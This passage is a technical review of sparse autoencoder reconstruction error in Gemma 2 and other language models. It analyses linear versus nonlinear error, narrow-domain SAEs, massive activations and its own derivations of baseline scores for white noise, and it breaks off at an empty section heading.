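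Engels and colleagues also predicted error on individual tokens. For every pair of SAEs at layer 20 of the 9B model with an L0 near 60, they multiplied the smaller SAE's squared error on a token by one constant to predict the larger SAE's. The predictions were good, though they got worse as the two SAEs differed more in size. Larger SAEs therefore mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. When they plotted 100 tokens separately, the linear error shrank with width on each token while the nonlinear error stayed about the same, so the constant average nonlinear error is not the result of large changes on individual tokens canceling out. Adding the size of the smaller SAE's nonlinear error as a second predictor reduced the unexplained part of the prediction by up to 5%.

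### Whether the parts differ in kind

A regression can split any vector into a part it predicts and a remainder, so the split is informative only if the two parts behave differently. Engels and colleagues ran three comparisons to test whether they do.

The first test applied to each part was the norm test, which checks whether a linear function of the activation predicts a vector's squared length. It should if the vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that rarely fire together. The activation itself passes almost perfectly. Across the 329 SAEs, the linear error scored notably higher than the nonlinear error, which the paper interprets as a sign that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn. The comparison is not quite even, because the linear error is by definition a matrix times the activation and would be expected to score well partly for that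 reason.

Next, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, at layer 20 of the 9B model. The two parts are about equally large, so neither new SAE had an advantage from the size of its part. Each trained on about 100 million tokens. The SAE for the nonlinear error left about 0.59 of the variance unexplained, against 0.54 for the linear error. Both are much worse than the original SAE, which leaves about 0.31 of the activation's variance unexplained. This suggests that even the linear error is hard to write as a sparse sum. The difference of 0.05 between the new SAEs is small by comparison, and it rests on the errors of a single SAE.

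They then scored how interpretable the new latents were. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, read text on which a latent fired, wrote a description of the latent, and predicted from the description alone whether the latent would fire on other text. The test covered 1,000 random latents from each SAE, with seven examples from each tenth of a latent's firing strength and 50 examples on which it was silent. Latents from the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher at every firing strength.

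Replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction makes the language model worse at predicting the next token, which raises its cross-entropy loss. Engels and colleagues added back either the linear or the nonlinear error and measured how much of the increase this undid. For example, if the reconstruction raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.4 and adding back the linear error lowers it to 2.2, the linear error accounts for half the increase. On SAEs at layer 20 of the 9B model, each part undid roughly the share one would expect from its size, and the linear error perhaps slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore can't be ignored as harmless.

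Engels and colleagues summarise earlier work that compared the whole error with noise. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors raise a model's loss more than random perturbations of the same length. In follow-up studies this gap disappeared when the random perturbation pointed along the difference between two real activations. Such directions were thus a better stand-in for the SAE's error than random ones.

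### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

A weak encoder could produce nonlinear error even with a good dictionary, because it might choose the wrong latents or give them the wrong strengths. Engels and colleagues tested this with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that keeps the decoder fixed and searches for good coefficients for each input, adding latents one at a time. They allowed it as many latents on each input as the original encoder used. On the layer 20 SAEs, this reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. They suggest that gradient pursuit corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage. If so, most of the nonlinear error comes from the dictionary or from the activations themselves, although gradient pursuit is a greedy search and does not guarantee the best coefficients.

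Information from earlier in the model was more useful. In Gemma 2, the activation after layer 20 is the sum of the activation after layer 19 and the outputs of layer 20's two components, attention and a small feed-forward network. Gemma Scope has SAEs for all three. Depending on which SAE was used, a linear function of its output predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. This might help in tracing how a model computes something, but it leaves most of the error unexplained.

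In the same experiment, the output of the layer 20 SAE itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues warn that this figure is misleading, and a short calculation shows why. Rearranging the definitions gives

$$\hat x = x - e = (I - B)\,x - b - r ,$$

so the SAE's output contains the nonlinear error with a minus sign. A least-squares residual such as $r$ is uncorrelated with $x$, and nothing else in the expression cancels it. Any SAE with nonlinear error would therefore show some correlation here, whatever the cause of that error.

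### SAEs for a single subject

How much an SAE misses depends on the range of its training text as well as its dictionary size. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs only on clinical text, about 195,000 question-and-answer examples with some 50 million tokens. They used layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models, with between 16,000 and about a million latents for the 9B model. Their SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at the same L0.

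O'Neill and colleagues then ran both regressions on the 9B model, and the activation predicted the size and direction of the clinical SAEs' error less well than it did for the Gemma Scope SAEs. They conclude that an SAE trained on a narrow subject learns most of the linear structure in that subject, leaving a smaller and more nonlinear error. This agrees with the effect of width in the Gemma Scope data, since in both cases the linear error shrinks when the SAE has more latents for the features in its data.

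They also measured shrinkage directly, by finding the factor by which rescaling the reconstructions would minimise the squared error. It was close to 1 for their own SAEs and for Gemma Scope. This supports the conclusion from the cosine test and suggests that the 10% shortfall in length comes mostly from missing components rather than from coefficients that are generally too small.

O'Neill and colleagues report that $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ is higher for the clinical SAEs, although the total error is smaller. This claim is harder to accept as it stands, because the nonlinear part can't be larger than the total. If the total fell by 15 to 20 points from 0.31, it would be between 0.11 and 0.16, so the nonlinear part could not exceed the 0.16 estimated above for Gemma Scope on general text. The claim may still be true on clinical text, where the Gemma Scope SAEs may have a different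 nonlinear error. It may also refer to the nonlinear share of the remaining error, which has clearly risen.

Memorisation could also have made the clinical SAEs look better than they were. The largest had about 47 training tokens per latent, and the description of the method includes no mention of held-out text.

### Newer models and SAE collections

A search of preprints found no work that repeats the two regressions on models or SAE collections from 2026. A September 2026 survey of the field by Shi and colleagues gives the 2024 numbers and no later ones. The published evidence on linear and nonlinear error thus comes from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024.

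More recent work has measured how large the error is, and found that the usual summary can be badly misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which a few coordinates take huge values on some tokens. Because of these values, between 70% and 99.9% of the activation's variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly and gets most of its score from it. If the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then the unexplained variance outside it is approximately

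$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1 - w_1} .$$

If the dominant direction holds 90% of the variance ($w_1 = 0.9$), an SAE that misses 2% of the total variance misses 20% of the variance outside that direction. On Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's own SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

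The distortion is small for the SAEs that Engels and colleagues used, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The fraction of variance unexplained outside the dominant direction is 1.02 to 1.05 times the fraction over all directions. They also dropped the first 200 tokens, which probably helped, because the huge values in Llama 3.1 8B occur mainly at the first position. Leaving that position out reduces the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. The ratio is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, the successor that Google released in 2025. It is about 99 for Qwen Scope, a 2026 collection, but falls to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers tested after removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths.

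Anyone repeating the measurement on these collections would therefore have to state which tokens they include. On unfiltered Qwen activations, the nonlinear unexplained variance would be close to zero because it is divided by the variance of the activation, which is large there. The score on the vector test would not shrink this way, because it is divided by the variance of the error itself.

Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the output, a remedy similar to the dense side channel that Engels and colleagues had proposed adding next to the sparse latents. This reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B, but only by 0.8 to 4.9% on the other models they tested. Their standard SAEs, with 64 active latents, had left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. In most of these models,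 then, most of the error comes from something other than the one dominant direction, and Delisle and Tan's main experiments do not test how much of that error can be predicted from the activation.

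## What linear predictability does and does not show

The activation predicts a good part of an SAE's error, but this doesn't show that the error has structure. White noise would also score well above zero, because the activation used to make the prediction already contains the noise. O'Neill and colleagues make a similar inference from predictability to structure when they take a higher score on the vector test as a sign that the SAE has missed linear features. The scores derived below for white noise and other simple errors are this text's own calculations, not published results, and they need only standard regression algebra.

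### White noise on the vector test

Let $x = s + n$, where $s$ is the planted sum and $n$ is white noise of variance $v$, independent of $s$. Suppose the SAE is perfect and returns exactly $s$, so that its error is $n$. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of $s$, meaning the variances of the signal along its principal axes. Along axis $i$ the activation has variance $\lambda_i + v$. Its covariance with the noise is $v$, because the signal is independent of the noise and contributes nothing. The best linear prediction of $n_i$ is therefore

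$$\hat n_i = \frac{v}{\lambda_i + v}\,x_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat n_i) = \frac{v^2}{\lambda_i + v} .$$

Dividing by the noise variance $v$ gives the share of $n_i$ that the regression explains, and averaging over axes gives the score:

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{v}{\lambda_i + v} .$$

White noise has the same variance along every axis, so the average is the same in any coordinate system and equals the explained share of the total error variance. The gap between these two quantities, which complicates the published scores, doesn't arise here.

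Where the signal is strong, $x_i$ is mostly signal and predicts the noise badly. Where the signal is weak, $x_i$ is mostly noise, and copying it predicts the noise well. The score thus depends on how evenly the signal spreads over the space. Take 100 dimensions with $v = 1$ and an unexplained variance of 10%, so that the noise has total variance 100 and the signal 900. If the signal has variance 9 in every direction, each term of the sum is $1/10$ and the score is 0.10. If the signal has variance 22.5 in 40 directions and none in the other 60, the score is

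$$\frac{40 \cdot \tfrac{1}{23.5} + 60 \cdot 1}{100} \approx 0.62 .$$

The SAE is perfect and the noise is the same in both cases. The second score falls within the 0.15 to 0.72 range that Engels and colleagues measured on language models.

Language model activations don't have 60% of their directions empty, but a smoother decline in variance across directions has a similar effect. Suppose the signal's variance along axis $i$ is proportional to $1/i$ in 3,584 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 9B's activations, and white noise makes up 20% of the total variance. The formula then gives a score of 0.47. Since the $1/i$ decline is assumed, not measured on Gemma, this result shows only that a score of about half is unremarkable for white noise.

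Engels and colleagues cite a cosine of about 0.5 between the predicted error and the activation as evidence against shrinkage, but this cosine does not rule out white noise either. In the example with 40 signal directions, the average squared length is 61.7 for the prediction and 1,000 for the activation, and their average inner product is 100. The cosine is therefore about $100/\sqrt{61.7 \cdot 1000} \approx 0.40$.

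### The lowest score an error can have

White noise is only one case. A more general argument gives a minimum score for almost any error, including that of a well-fitted SAE on real activations. Measure every vector from its mean, write $e = x - \hat x$ for the error and $\hat e$ for its best linear prediction from $x$, and suppose that the error is uncorrelated in total with the reconstruction:

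$$\mathbb{E}[\hat x \cdot e] = 0 .$$

The remainder $e - \hat e$ is uncorrelated with $x$, as every least-squares remainder is, so

$$\mathbb{E}[x \cdot \hat e] = \mathbb{E}[x \cdot e] = \mathbb{E}[\hat x \cdot e] + \mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2 .$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $(\mathbb{E}[x\cdot\hat e])^2 \le \mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat e\rVert^2$. Putting the two together and rearranging gives

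$$R^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat e\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2} \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2} = \mathrm{FVU} .$$

An SAE that leaves 30% of the variance unexplained therefore has an error that scores at least 0.30, whatever the error consists of. Predicting the error as $0.30\,x$ always reaches this minimum, so the null value for the vector test should be the fraction of variance unexplained, not zero.

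Zero total correlation is a mild condition. It holds if the error has mean zero and rescaling all of an SAE's reconstructions by one factor can't reduce the squared error. The rescaling factor that O'Neill and colleagues computed was close to 1 for their own SAEs and for Gemma Scope. The argument still holds when a sparsity penalty causes shrinkage. Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that, after a suitable rescaling, the best dictionary for the penalised objective is a ridge regression of the activations on the latents, meaning least squares with a penalty on the size of the dictionary's entries. It follows from his formula that $\mathbb{E}[\hat x\cdot e]$ equals the penalty times the dictionary's total squared length, up to a constant. This is positive, so it increases $\mathbb{E}[x \cdot e]$ and raises the minimum. The argument fails for SAEs whose reconstructions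 are too long, which might happen on text unlike their training data.

Compared with this null value, the published scores look less striking. For the layer 20 SAEs with an L0 near 60, the linear part is about half the error at 16,000 latents, against a minimum of 0.31. At a million latents, the fits imply a score of about 0.27, against a minimum of 0.22. The smaller SAE's score is thus clearly above its minimum, while the larger SAE's is only slightly above. This comparison is approximate because it relies on fitted curves and because the bound applies to the share of total error variance, while most published scores are averages over coordinates.

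Among errors that are independent of the signal, coloured noise can score lower than white noise. If the noise's variance along each axis is a ninth of the signal's, the regression explains 10% of the noise along every axis. This equals the unexplained variance and is the minimum score, even though the noise follows the signal's geometry and is therefore about as structured as independent noise can be. White noise scores higher whenever the signal's variance is uneven across axes. A high score on the vector test therefore fits white noise well, but it also fits absent features in directions that little else uses.

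This weakens O'Neill and colleagues' inference from lower scores that their clinical SAEs missed fewer linear features than Gemma Scope's. The clinical SAEs also leave less variance unexplained, which lowers the minimum by the same amount. White noise alone produces this pattern. In the example with variances proportional to $1/i$, halving $v$ lowers the unexplained variance from 0.20 to 0.11 and the score from 0.47 to 0.32, although no feature is missing in either case. Their conclusion may well be right, since a smaller total error is evidence that the SAE has learned more, but the lower score adds little further evidence.

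### What the norm test adds

The norm test, which predicts the error's squared length, separates independent noise from other errors much better. Keep the perfect SAE with error $n$, and suppose that $n$ is independent of the signal and symmetric, so that $n$ and $-n$ are equally likely. The covariance between the activation and the error's squared length is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, \lVert n\rVert^2) = \mathrm{Cov}(s, \lVert n\rVert^2) + \mathbb{E}\big[n\,\lVert n\rVert^2\big] = 0 .$$

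The first term is zero by independence, and the second is zero because the contributions from $n$ and $-n$ cancel. A linear function of $x$ can't predict a quantity uncorrelated with $x$, so the score is zero. With the sample sizes Engels and colleagues used, overfitting alone would make the score on test data about $-0.02$.

A real SAE absorbs some of the noise, and the amount depends on how many latents fire, but this has little effect on the score. If an SAE fits $k$ correct directions by least squares in 768 dimensions with $v = 1$, the squared length of its error has mean $768 - k$. If $k$ varies like a Poisson count with mean 34, that variation adds 34 to the variance of the squared length, while the noise itself contributes about 1,468. Predicting $k$ perfectly would explain only about 2% of the variance.

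The measured scores of 0.70 to 0.95 therefore rule out symmetric noise independent of the signal as the main explanation for why the error is large on some inputs and small on others. The argument does not assume equal variance in every direction, so it also applies to coloured Gaussian noise. The norm test does not show whether the noise is white or coloured.

Engels and colleagues take a high score as a sign of absent features, and they give a proof for the simplest case. If the features are perpendicular and feature $i$ always has strength $s_i$ when active, then the probe $a = \sum_i s_i v_i$ gives $a^\top x = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} s_i^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2$, which predicts the squared length perfectly. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, they report a correlation of only 0.73 between prediction and squared length. This appears to be an arithmetic slip, since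 their own formula gives $6/\sqrt{44} \approx 0.90$, or an $R^2$ of 0.82. Varying strengths therefore reduce the accuracy of the prediction less than they state.

They also checked the argument on directions that are known but only nearly perpendicular. They took reconstructions from a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,000 latents, without the offset, and fitted a probe to predict each reconstruction's squared length. The probe's inner product with each latent's direction was close to that latent's average strength, as the proof suggests.

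Absent features are enough to produce a high score, but noise that contains no features can also produce one. For example, in the input-dependent case from the first section, a feature has coefficient 4 on a quarter of inputs, and the noise is $n = \tfrac12 c\,u$, with $u$ white. If this case is extended to 1,000 dimensions, the squared length of the noise is about 4,000 when the feature is active and zero otherwise, and a linear function of the activation predicts this squared length with an $R^2$ of about 0.75. The vector test gives this noise the same score as ordinary white noise, because the test depends only on covariances, which are the same in both cases.

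A high score also doesn't limit how much of the error is independent noise. In many dimensions the squared length of white noise is nearly constant, so the noise adds little to the variance used to compute the score. Suppose an error in 1,000 dimensions consists of white noise with $v = 1$ and ten absent features. The features lie along perpendicular directions that the rest of the signal doesn't use, and each has coefficient 10 on a quarter of inputs. The noise accounts for 1,000 of the error's average squared length of 1,250, or 80%. The squared length has a variance of about 21,750, of which a linear probe explains about 18,760. The score is therefore 0.86, near the middle of the measured range.

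### Dense, introduced and absent error, premise by premise

To explain both results, Engels and colleagues use the decomposition from the first section, in which the error is the sum of a dense component, introduced error and absent features. They need several assumptions to estimate each part from the regressions.

The analysis starts from a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that some of a model's features are directions. Everything else in the activation goes into the dense component. That component can therefore include both Gaussian noise and curved features, and estimating its size doesn't show which of them is present.

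They then assume that the SAE learns the most common features and none of the dense component, because an SAE with few active latents can't represent something that spreads over many directions. This is reasonable for white noise but less safe for coloured noise, since an SAE could use a few latents that fire often to cover the strongest directions. The SAE may also miss some of the most common features, leaving them in the error along with the rarest. Shi and colleagues point out that a latent for a very frequent feature incurs the sparsity penalty on many inputs, so training may favour not learning that feature.

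The most important assumption is that no linear function of $x$ can predict any of the introduced error. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that if this is false, the method counts some introduced error as dense. It is false for uniform shrinkage, which leaves a perfectly linear error. Their gradient pursuit experiment suggests that it is false in other cases too, because choosing better latents and strengths reduced mainly the linearly predictable part of the error. Error from wrong strengths is introduced error by definition, so the linearly predictable part probably included some introduced error.

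They also need the dense component and the absent features to lie in a subspace perpendicular to the learned features. The regression can then isolate that subspace, and the part it fails to predict is exactly the introduced error. If no such subspace exists, they say, the unpredicted part is only an upper bound on the introduced error. The learned directions of an SAE with 16,000 latents in 3,584 dimensions almost certainly span the whole space, so the premise can hold only approximately, to the extent that the learned features contribute little variance in the directions of the absent ones.

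White noise violates this premise because it has variance in every direction, including those of the learned features. In the 100-dimensional example with an even signal, the regression predicts 10% of the noise. Treating the remainder as an estimate of the SAE's mistakes would attribute 90% of the error to them, although this SAE makes none. With the signal in 40 directions, the remainder is 38%.

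To separate the dense component from absent features, one extrapolates the SAE's unexplained variance to infinite width, where absent features disappear, and subtracts the nonlinear part. The linear error that remains is the dense component. Engels and colleagues suggest that linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense component, and that nonlinear error consists mostly of introduced error. They describe their tests as approximate, and although they argue that introduced error exists as a separate term, they leave the size of each term uncertain. Shi and colleagues are more cautious about the split itself. They note that the regression identifies a predictable part of the error, not interpretable features, and that the remainder may include more than nonlinear feature structure.

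### The calibration with Gaussian noise

Engels and colleagues tested the method on data where they controlled all three terms. They took a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 68, and replaced each activation $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction, $x' = \hat x$. This is a sparse sum of known directions, which fire with strengths and in combinations that resemble those in real activations. They then passed $x'$ through the SAE again. They switched off some of the latents to imitate absent features, added Gaussian noise to $x'$ to imitate the dense component, and added Gaussian noise to the SAE's output for $x'$ to imitate introduced error. They varied the noise levels and correlated the amounts they had added with the method's estimates.

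| Noise added to | Correlation with estimated dense component | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| the input, $x'$ | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| the SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each estimate mostly varies with the noise it is meant to measure. Because of the 0.14 figure, Engels and colleagues warn that some of the nonlinear error on real activations may come from the dense component.

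The result in the first row is also the best direct evidence against the inference that opened this section. Gaussian noise added to a realistic input ended up mostly in the linear part of the error, the part that a linear function of the noisy input can predict. If the two kinds of noise varied over similar ranges, the ratio of 0.14 to 0.90 suggests that only about a sixth of the input noise ended up in the nonlinear part. According to the white-noise formula, this happens when the signal is weak along most axes.

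The calibration is less informative about introduced error. Noise added to the SAE's output is independent of the input, so no function of the input can predict it. The test therefore assumes that introduced error is unpredictable and doesn't check this. A correlation also shows only that an estimate rises and falls with the true amount, so an estimate that was always half the true value would have a correlation of 1.

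Engels and colleagues used only Gaussian noise, and they report no run in which its variance differed by direction or its size depended on the input. The calculations above suggest that if the noise were coloured and followed the geometry of the signal, the regression would explain only a share of it equal to the fraction of variance unexplained, and the method would count the rest as introduced error. If such noise made up 10% of the activation's variance, the method would attribute 90% of the noise to the SAE. So the calibration supports the method for white noise on inputs shaped like an SAE's output, but it doesn't show how the method performs with structured noise.

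### The run on random vectors

The method failed in a second synthetic experiment. Engels and colleagues generated vectors in 4,000 dimensions as sums drawn from 100,000 random Gaussian directions, following a power law, with about 100 directions active at a time. They simulated an SAE, rather than training one, by leaving out some of the directions, and in the simplest case they added no noise. The error then consisted entirely of missing features, so the reconstruction plus the best linear prediction of the error should have explained a constant share of the variance, however many directions they left out. Instead, the share followed a parabola, and was lowest when they left out an intermediate number of directions.

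A short calculation predicts this shape. Suppose the omitted directions carry a share $p$ of the variance, and that the omitted part $a$ and the kept part $k$ are independent and each have equal variance in all directions. With total variance scaled to 1, the best linear prediction of $a$ from $x = a + k$ is $p\,x$, and what remains is

$$a - p\,x = (1-p)\,a - p\,k ,$$

with variance

$$(1-p)^2 p + p^2 (1-p) = p(1-p) .$$

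The unexplained share, $p(1-p)$, is zero when nothing or everything is missing and peaks at 0.25 when half the variance is missing. The explained share, $1 - p(1-p)$, is therefore a parabola with a minimum of 0.75 at $p = 1/2$. This should match the experiment only roughly, because Engels and colleagues plotted the share against the number of omitted directions, which isn't proportional to $p$ under a power law. A steep power law would also make the variance unequal across directions.

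In this setting the vector score equals $p$, the unexplained variance, so the omitted features get the lowest score possible. They are perfectly linear, and a wider SAE could learn every one of them, yet the method counts up to a quarter of the total variance as nonlinear error. This happens because random directions overlap evenly, so no part of the space is used by the missing features alone. The regression worked much better in the calibration on SAE reconstructions, presumably because the latents that Engels and colleagues switched off used directions where the others had little variance.

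$p(1-p)$ for the layer 20 SAEs is 0.21 at 16,000 latents and 0.17 at a million, while the measured nonlinear part is about 0.16 at both widths. At the larger width, absent features that overlap evenly with the learned ones could account for almost all of the nonlinear error even if the SAE made no mistakes. But if so, the nonlinear part should fall as the SAE grows, and the measured part hardly changes.

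Engels and colleagues found the failure unsurprising because, they suggest, random vectors lack the structure of SAE latents. They cite a study of GPT-2 in which synthetic activations behaved like real ones only after the researchers matched the sparsity of the latents and the cosines between them. If that is the cause, the method's success on language models depends on how the absent features are arranged relative to the learned ones. The calibration took this arrangement from the SAE's own latents, and the features an SAE fails to learn may be arranged differently.

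## What the structured part of real error consists of

Errors with different causes can get the same scores on the vector and norm tests, so experiments that change the SAE are more informative. If a suspected source of error is real, removing it, for instance by adding latents or searching for better coefficients, should measurably reduce the error.

### Absent rare features

An SAE has a fixed number of directions, and training favours those that remove the most squared error. Leaving out a feature that is active on a share $p$ of tokens adds about $p\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]$ to the squared error, where $c$ is the feature's coefficient on those tokens, so rare features are left out first. Each would add an error that is zero on most tokens, large on a few, and always in the same direction. This error would disappear once the SAE was wide enough to learn the feature.

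Engels and colleagues cite two studies of particular features that support this account. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic followed groups of concepts, such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that how often a concept occurs in text predicted whether an SAE learned it. Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes and found two kinds of new latent in the larger ones. Some added features that the smaller SAE lacked, and others were finer versions of features it already had.

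The fall in total error with width, from about 0.31 to 0.22 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, is harder to interpret. At a fixed L0, a larger SAE can't use more latents per token, so a newly learned feature has to replace something else. Suppose an SAE can use one latent per token, and a token contains a common feature with coefficient 1 and a rare one with coefficient 2. A small SAE that lacks the rare feature uses its latent for the common one, leaving a squared error of 4. A wider SAE uses its latent for the rare feature, leaving a squared error of 1. This remaining error comes from a feature that the SAE has learned but left inactive. Some of the error of a very wide SAE may be of this kind.

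### Directions of very large variance

Two kinds of outlier could add to the error: the large, nearly constant coordinates that Simon and colleagues studied, and the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan traced to huge values on some tokens.

A large constant coordinate increases the error indirectly. Many latents stay dead until the SAE's offset absorbs the constant, which happens slowly, and the features those latents could have learned stay in the error. In the planted data of Simon and colleagues, the offset had covered about 90% of the activation mean after 2 million training steps when the outlier measure $\gamma$ was 20, but only 50 to 70% when $\gamma$ was 30 or more. At $\gamma = 40$, starting the offset at the activation mean cut the reconstruction error by a factor of ten and raised the average cosine between the planted directions and their closest latents from 0.38 to 0.97.

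The same remedy reduced the share of latents dead at the start of training from 83% to almost none in ESM3, a protein sequence model. But Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried. This mechanism therefore matters for protein and vision models but probably explains little of the error on language models.

In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, error along the dominant direction made up less than 0.3% of the total error, though that direction can still cause error in other directions.

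An SAE typically reconstructs the dominant direction with several latents that each point only partly along it. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles, and found between 38 and 106 of them per model. Tiles could add to the error in two ways. Two tiles that contribute $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ add up to $(6, 0)$, so their sideways parts cancel, but imperfect cancellation would leave error. Tiles also use up active latents that could have described something else.

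The evidence is against the first possibility. On GPT-2, adding a penalty on the size of the latents changed which latents did this job. The share of the 50 most important latents that recurred between training runs rose from 6% to 95%, but the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction fell only from 0.1394 to 0.1387. The choice of latents seems to have very little effect on an SAE's error, though it seems to matter a lot for interpreting the SAE.

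The second possibility has more support. On tokens with massive values, the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions somewhat aligned with the dominant one. Delisle and Tan remove that direction before training, which they call bypass. This frees those latents, which may be why it reduced the error outside that direction. Bypass also gives the SAE one extra coefficient, so they repeated the comparison with 63 latents plus that coefficient. Between 68% and 80% of the reduction remained on three models, and 99% on Qwen. However, about 84% of the reduction on GPT-2 came from ordinary tokens, so the latents freed on massive tokens directly explain only about a sixth of it.

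### Dense components

The sparsity penalty makes an SAE less likely to learn a component that is present on nearly every token, because a latent for it would incur the penalty almost every time. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, suggested that the penalty keeps some dense features out of the dictionary. If such a component stayed in the error, it would have a similar size on most tokens and would not shrink as the SAE grew. The linear error that remains at a million latents, about 0.06 of the variance, could consist of such components, but white noise would give the same measurements.

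SAEs learn some dense components. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work that found pairs of frequently firing latents in Gemma Scope that point opposite ways along the dominant direction. This contradicts Engels and colleagues' assumption that a sparse SAE learns none of the dense part, at least where that part is concentrated in a few directions.

### Features that are curves or planes

Engels and colleagues cite circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama, and "onion-like" features in recurrent networks that cannot be isolated in any linear subspace.

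To see what error a circular feature would leave, suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. An SAE could reconstruct every point exactly with four latents, two along each axis in opposite directions, but it would usually have to fire two at once. If sparsity pressure leads it to fire only one, it can place latents at regular intervals around the circle and use the nearest. With the best coefficient, the error has length $|\sin\varphi|$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the point and the latent's direction. For $K$ latents the mean squared error is

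$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/K)}{2\pi/K}\right),$$

which is 0.050 for eight latents and 0.013 for sixteen. Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter.

This error is almost entirely nonlinear. With eight latents, the best linear prediction of the error is, by symmetry, $0.05\,x$. It explains only 5% of the error, the lowest possible score for an SAE that leaves 5% of the variance unexplained. In the norm test, a linear function of the point's position cannot predict the error's length at all, because the length rises and falls eight times around the circle.

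Curved features would therefore help to explain why part of the error is nonlinear, but they fit less well with how that part changes as SAEs grow. Adding latents to a circle would reduce the nonlinear part quickly, yet it stays constant at the two middle layers with the most SAEs. Curved features could still contribute there if larger SAEs mostly use their new latents elsewhere. At other layers the nonlinear part does seem to fall somewhat with width, which would fit a contribution from curves. Engels and colleagues do not estimate how much of the error comes from curved features, whose possible contribution also complicates extrapolating from width.

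### Introduced error

An SAE can also make errors on features it has learned, because a firing threshold can cause error even if the latent's direction is perfect. For example, suppose a feature is inactive on 90% of tokens and otherwise has a coefficient spread evenly between 0 and 4, and a JumpReLU latent returns the exact coefficient if it exceeds 2 and zero otherwise. The error then equals the coefficient when the coefficient is below 2, and is zero above. A straight line fitted to this relationship explains only about 10% of the error's variance, so about 90% of the error is nonlinear even though the feature is perfectly linear.

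Error from dropping weak features should fall as L0 rises, because the SAE can then keep more of them. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part of the error does fall. Their gradient pursuit experiment would not have detected error from dropped features, because it kept the original number of latents per token. The small gain from that experiment shows that the encoder chose reasonably within that limit, but not how much error the limit causes.

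Wrong directions are another possible cause. According to *A is for Absorption*, optimising for sparsity distorts dictionaries whenever the true features form a hierarchy, which is called feature absorption. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, one for words that begin with S and the other for the word "snake", so that the first is active whenever the second is. If both have coefficient 1, the activation is $(1, 1)$, and a single latent along the diagonal reconstructs it exactly, whereas two correct latents would both have to fire. If the coefficients are 1.5 and 0.5, the same latent reconstructs the activation as $(1, 1)$ and leaves an error of $(0.5, -0.5)$, whose squared length is 20% of the activation's.

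*A is for Absorption* tests hundreds of SAEs for language models and suggests that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to remove absorption. An error that persists as the SAE grows would match the constant nonlinear part of SAE error. But detecting absorption does not measure how much variance it leaves unexplained, so the match is only suggestive.

In planted data, introduced error occurs even when the dictionary is good. A commenter on Gurnee's post pointed out that SAEs trained on sparse synthetic data don't reach zero reconstruction error even when they recover the planted directions well, and that noise increases the error.

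### How much of the error these sources explain

For the 16,000-latent SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, widening the dictionary 64-fold removes 0.09 of the 0.31 unexplained variance, or 29% of the error. Better coefficients remove 3 to 5%. Delisle and Tan's bypass removed at most 4.9% on the models other than Qwen, though with different SAEs. These shares add up to less than 40% even if they do not overlap, so at least 60% of this SAE's error has no identified source. At a million latents, only the two smaller shares apply, and about 90% of the error has no identified source.

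These figures probably understate the role of absent features, since a million latents may still be too few. The gain of O'Neill and colleagues' clinical SAEs over Gemma Scope can be read as 15 to 20 points of variance. If all of that gain came from features too rare in general text for Gemma Scope to have learned, absent features would account for between half and two-thirds of an error of 0.31. This estimate is generous, given the different text and the risk of memorisation.

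The 29% could also overestimate the contribution of absent features, because a wider SAE places more latents along curved features and splits existing features. None of the experiments separates these effects. The unattributed error could still contain features, since the norm test showed that the error's size depends on the input.

### Whether the model treats the error like random noise

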